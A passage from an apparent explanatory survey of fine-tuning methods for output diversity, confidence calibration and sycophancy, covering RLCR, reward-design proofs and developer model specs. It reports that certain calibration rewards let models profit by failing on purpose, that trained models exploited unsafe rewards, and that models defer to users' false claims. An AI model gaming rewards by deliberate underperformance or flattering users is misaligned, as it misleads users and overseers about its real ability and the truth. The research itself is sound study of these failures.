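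More variety isn't always an improvement. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with the people they were meant to imitate. For survey questions, they calculated how often two answers from a model matched and divided this by how often two people from the same demographic group agreed. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the group, and a higher ratio means it is too uniform.

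They tested four small assistants on two American surveys and one international one. Three had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth started closer to 1. After SFT on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four had typical ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. However, small datasets could move the ratio further from 1. Early in training, the fourth assistant's ratio rose to 2.2 on one survey.

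A second experiment compared the structure of people's and models' solutions to programming problems. Programs from two Gemma models were less varied than the human programs, and those from two Qwen models were more varied. SFT on the human programs moved all four models closer to the human level of variety.

In the theory behind these results, Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model's matching rate can differ from its target's by at most the square root of the KL divergence between target and model. If that divergence is 0.01, the two rates differ by at most 0.1. A model that learns the target well must therefore have about the right diversity, but a model can have the right diversity without learning the target. If 70% of a group answers yes and a model says yes only 30% of the time, two answers from the model match as often as two answers from the group, even though the model favors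 the opposite answer.

This fits the findings of Springer and colleagues. SFT moves the variety of a model's answers toward that of its training examples, so it reduces variety when the examples are narrow but can increase it when they are varied human answers. But few datasets contain many people's answers to the same request.

Dierking and colleagues let developers set the target themselves. Their method, stance-distribution matching, adds a second penalty to RLHF, which grows as the mix of perspectives in the model's answers moves away from a chosen mix. If gamma is the weight of this penalty, the optimal share of each perspective is proportional to

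(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − w) · (target share)^w, where w = γ / (β + γ).

Suppose ordinary RLHF with a beta of 0.1 would make a model recommend detailed travel plans 99% of the time, and the developer wants an even split. A gamma of 0.1 lowers the share to 91%, and 0.9 lowers it to 61%. Within each perspective, answers keep the relative probabilities that ordinary RLHF would give them, so the model still favors the best arguments for each side.

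One language model decides which prompts the target applies to, and another rates the position each answer takes. The method combines these ratings across prompts, because a separate estimate for each prompt would need many samples. A model could therefore meet a target of an even split by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. In two preliminary tests on a small Llama model, the mix of answers on one cultural dimension moved closer to its target while training rewarded a particular side of another dimension. Somebody still has to choose the target, and people disagree about what it should be for contested questions.

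### Rewarding accurate confidence

Ordinary RLVR gives the same reward whatever confidence a model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this with a method called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and earns

z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one at full confidence earns −1.

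Let p be the true chance that the answer is right. With probability p the model loses (1 − c)², and otherwise it loses c². The average loss is

p · (1 − c)² + (1 − p) · c² = (c − p)² + p · (1 − p).

Subtracting this from the average reward for correctness, which is p, gives

average reward = p² − (c − p)².

The second term is zero when c equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the average reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. If that chance is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 1 gives only 0.40. The remaining term, p², is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the reward also favors giving the answer most likely to be right.

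This second incentive is easy to lose. If the reward only penalized the squared error, a model with a 70% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of at least 0.21, but it could avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence.

A logarithmic penalty has the same weakness even when the reward for correctness remains. If the model states confidence c, it receives 1 + log c for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one. For any given answer, its best strategy is still to state its true chance of being right. But a model with a 50% chance then receives 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence receives 0. The model does better by failing on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. Squared error avoids this problem because the penalty never exceeds 1, the reward for a right answer.

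Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed. The table gives accuracy and ECE (in percentage points) for those questions and six other tests.

| | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
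| Base model | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The improvement on the trained task came with a loss of less than a point of accuracy. In a second run, on mathematics, ECE was 26 points with RLVR and 10 with RLCR, again with almost the same accuracy. RLCR was weaker on unfamiliar tasks, where its ECE of 21 points was still poor. It also made answers longer, because the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty. Without that analysis, answers to the trained task were nearly as short as RLVR's, and the ECE was 9 points. Brief SFT on example analyses improved calibration further, but in the mathematics run it lowered accuracy on other tests from 50.9% to 43.8%.

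In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out more generally which rewards a model can exploit. The squared error is safe only if its weight is no greater than that of correctness. With twice the weight, a model with a 30% chance of being right would earn at best 0.3 − 2 · 0.21 = −0.12, so it would do better to fail on purpose. In the experiments, models learned to exploit unsafe rewards on some questions. The researchers also designed safe rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models tended to err in the expected direction. A developer of a medical assistant could use this to make the model more likely to be underconfident than overconfident.

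Stated confidence can also change with the wording of the answer. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained with RLCR gave different confidences for answers that meant the same thing. Its method instead trains sampled confidence, which is measured by how often the model's answers to the same question agree. The model answers each question eight times, and it earns extra reward when a right answer agrees with the other seven or a wrong answer disagrees with them.

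Suppose five of the eight answers date the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1989 and three date it to 1991. Each wrong answer differs from five of the other seven, so it gets 5/7 of the full bonus. If the three wrong answers had all given different years, each would have got the full bonus. The model therefore learns to vary its wrong answers, and agreement between samples becomes a sign that an answer is right.

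Across four sets of questions, the method gave a Llama model an average ECE of 10.8 points, compared with 18.6 under ordinary RLVR, and a Qwen model 11.1 points, compared with 25.8. Accuracy on the trained task was 3.8 points lower than with RLVR for Llama and about 1 point lower for Qwen. The method deliberately makes right answers agree, which suits questions of fact, but applying the same reward to stories or jokes would push a model toward mode collapse.

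A remedy for lost diversity can also improve the calibration of token probabilities. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, DPO made a model's probabilities on two multiple-choice tests much less calibrated than they had been after SFT. With a higher alpha, calibration was better than before DPO, and accuracy stayed about the same. This supports the idea that a small beta causes part of the loss in both diversity and calibration, at least for this model.

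### Reducing deference

Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest change to the reward that stops RLHF from increasing agreement with false claims. It is a fixed penalty on every answer that agrees with the user's mistake:

penalty = β · log( m_agree / m_correct ),

where m_agree and m_correct are the averages defined earlier for agreeing and correcting answers. If m_agree is the smaller of the two, no penalty is necessary. At the optimum, the penalty keeps the rate of agreement where it was before training and leaves the relative probabilities of the agreeing answers unchanged, as it does for the correcting ones.

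In the earlier example of a model with a few charming answers, training raised agreement from 20% to 79%. A penalty of about 0.27 on all agreeing answers would have kept the rate at 20%.

The penalty prevents an increase in deference but doesn't reduce what a model already has, and much sycophancy is present after SFT, before RLHF begins. A developer also needs a reliable way to tell when a user is wrong, since penalizing agreement with true claims would train the model to disagree with users who are right.

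Others have changed the training data, including Wei and colleagues, who wrote examples in which a user gives an opinion about a claim and the right answer doesn't depend on that opinion. They left out claims the model couldn't already judge correctly. A short round of SFT on these examples made Google's PaLM models agree with users less often on new kinds of prompt. But a model trained on such examples learns to ignore all opinions, even those of users who are often right.

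The largest measured effect comes from Blank and colleagues, who cut capitulation in Olmo 3 to 0.6% by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. The swap teaches the assistant to imitate a much weaker model, so it isn't a practical remedy. But developers could measure capitulation in the models that supply their answers and choose ones that capitulate less.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including sycophancy and deception, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy through training once they can measure it well. The measure has to include cases where the user is right, or the agents may select methods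 that make a model resist correct users too.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. In the early 2025 versions of its document, the Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to flatter users or always agree with them, and to keep the facts in an answer the same however a user phrases the question. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the five is honesty and transparency, and the foundation is faithfulness to human intent.

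Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, covers disagreement in more detail. Anthropic asks Claude to express exactly as much confidence as it has, to avoid even white lies, and to tell people things they may not want to hear. Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason, and should not give vague answers merely to avoid controversy. On divisive political questions, it should offer balanced information and generally not volunteer its own opinions, and it may decline to share a view, which is different from pretending to agree.

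A model can fall short of these aims. OpenAI's Model Spec already included an instruction against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the company released the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw for being sycophantic.
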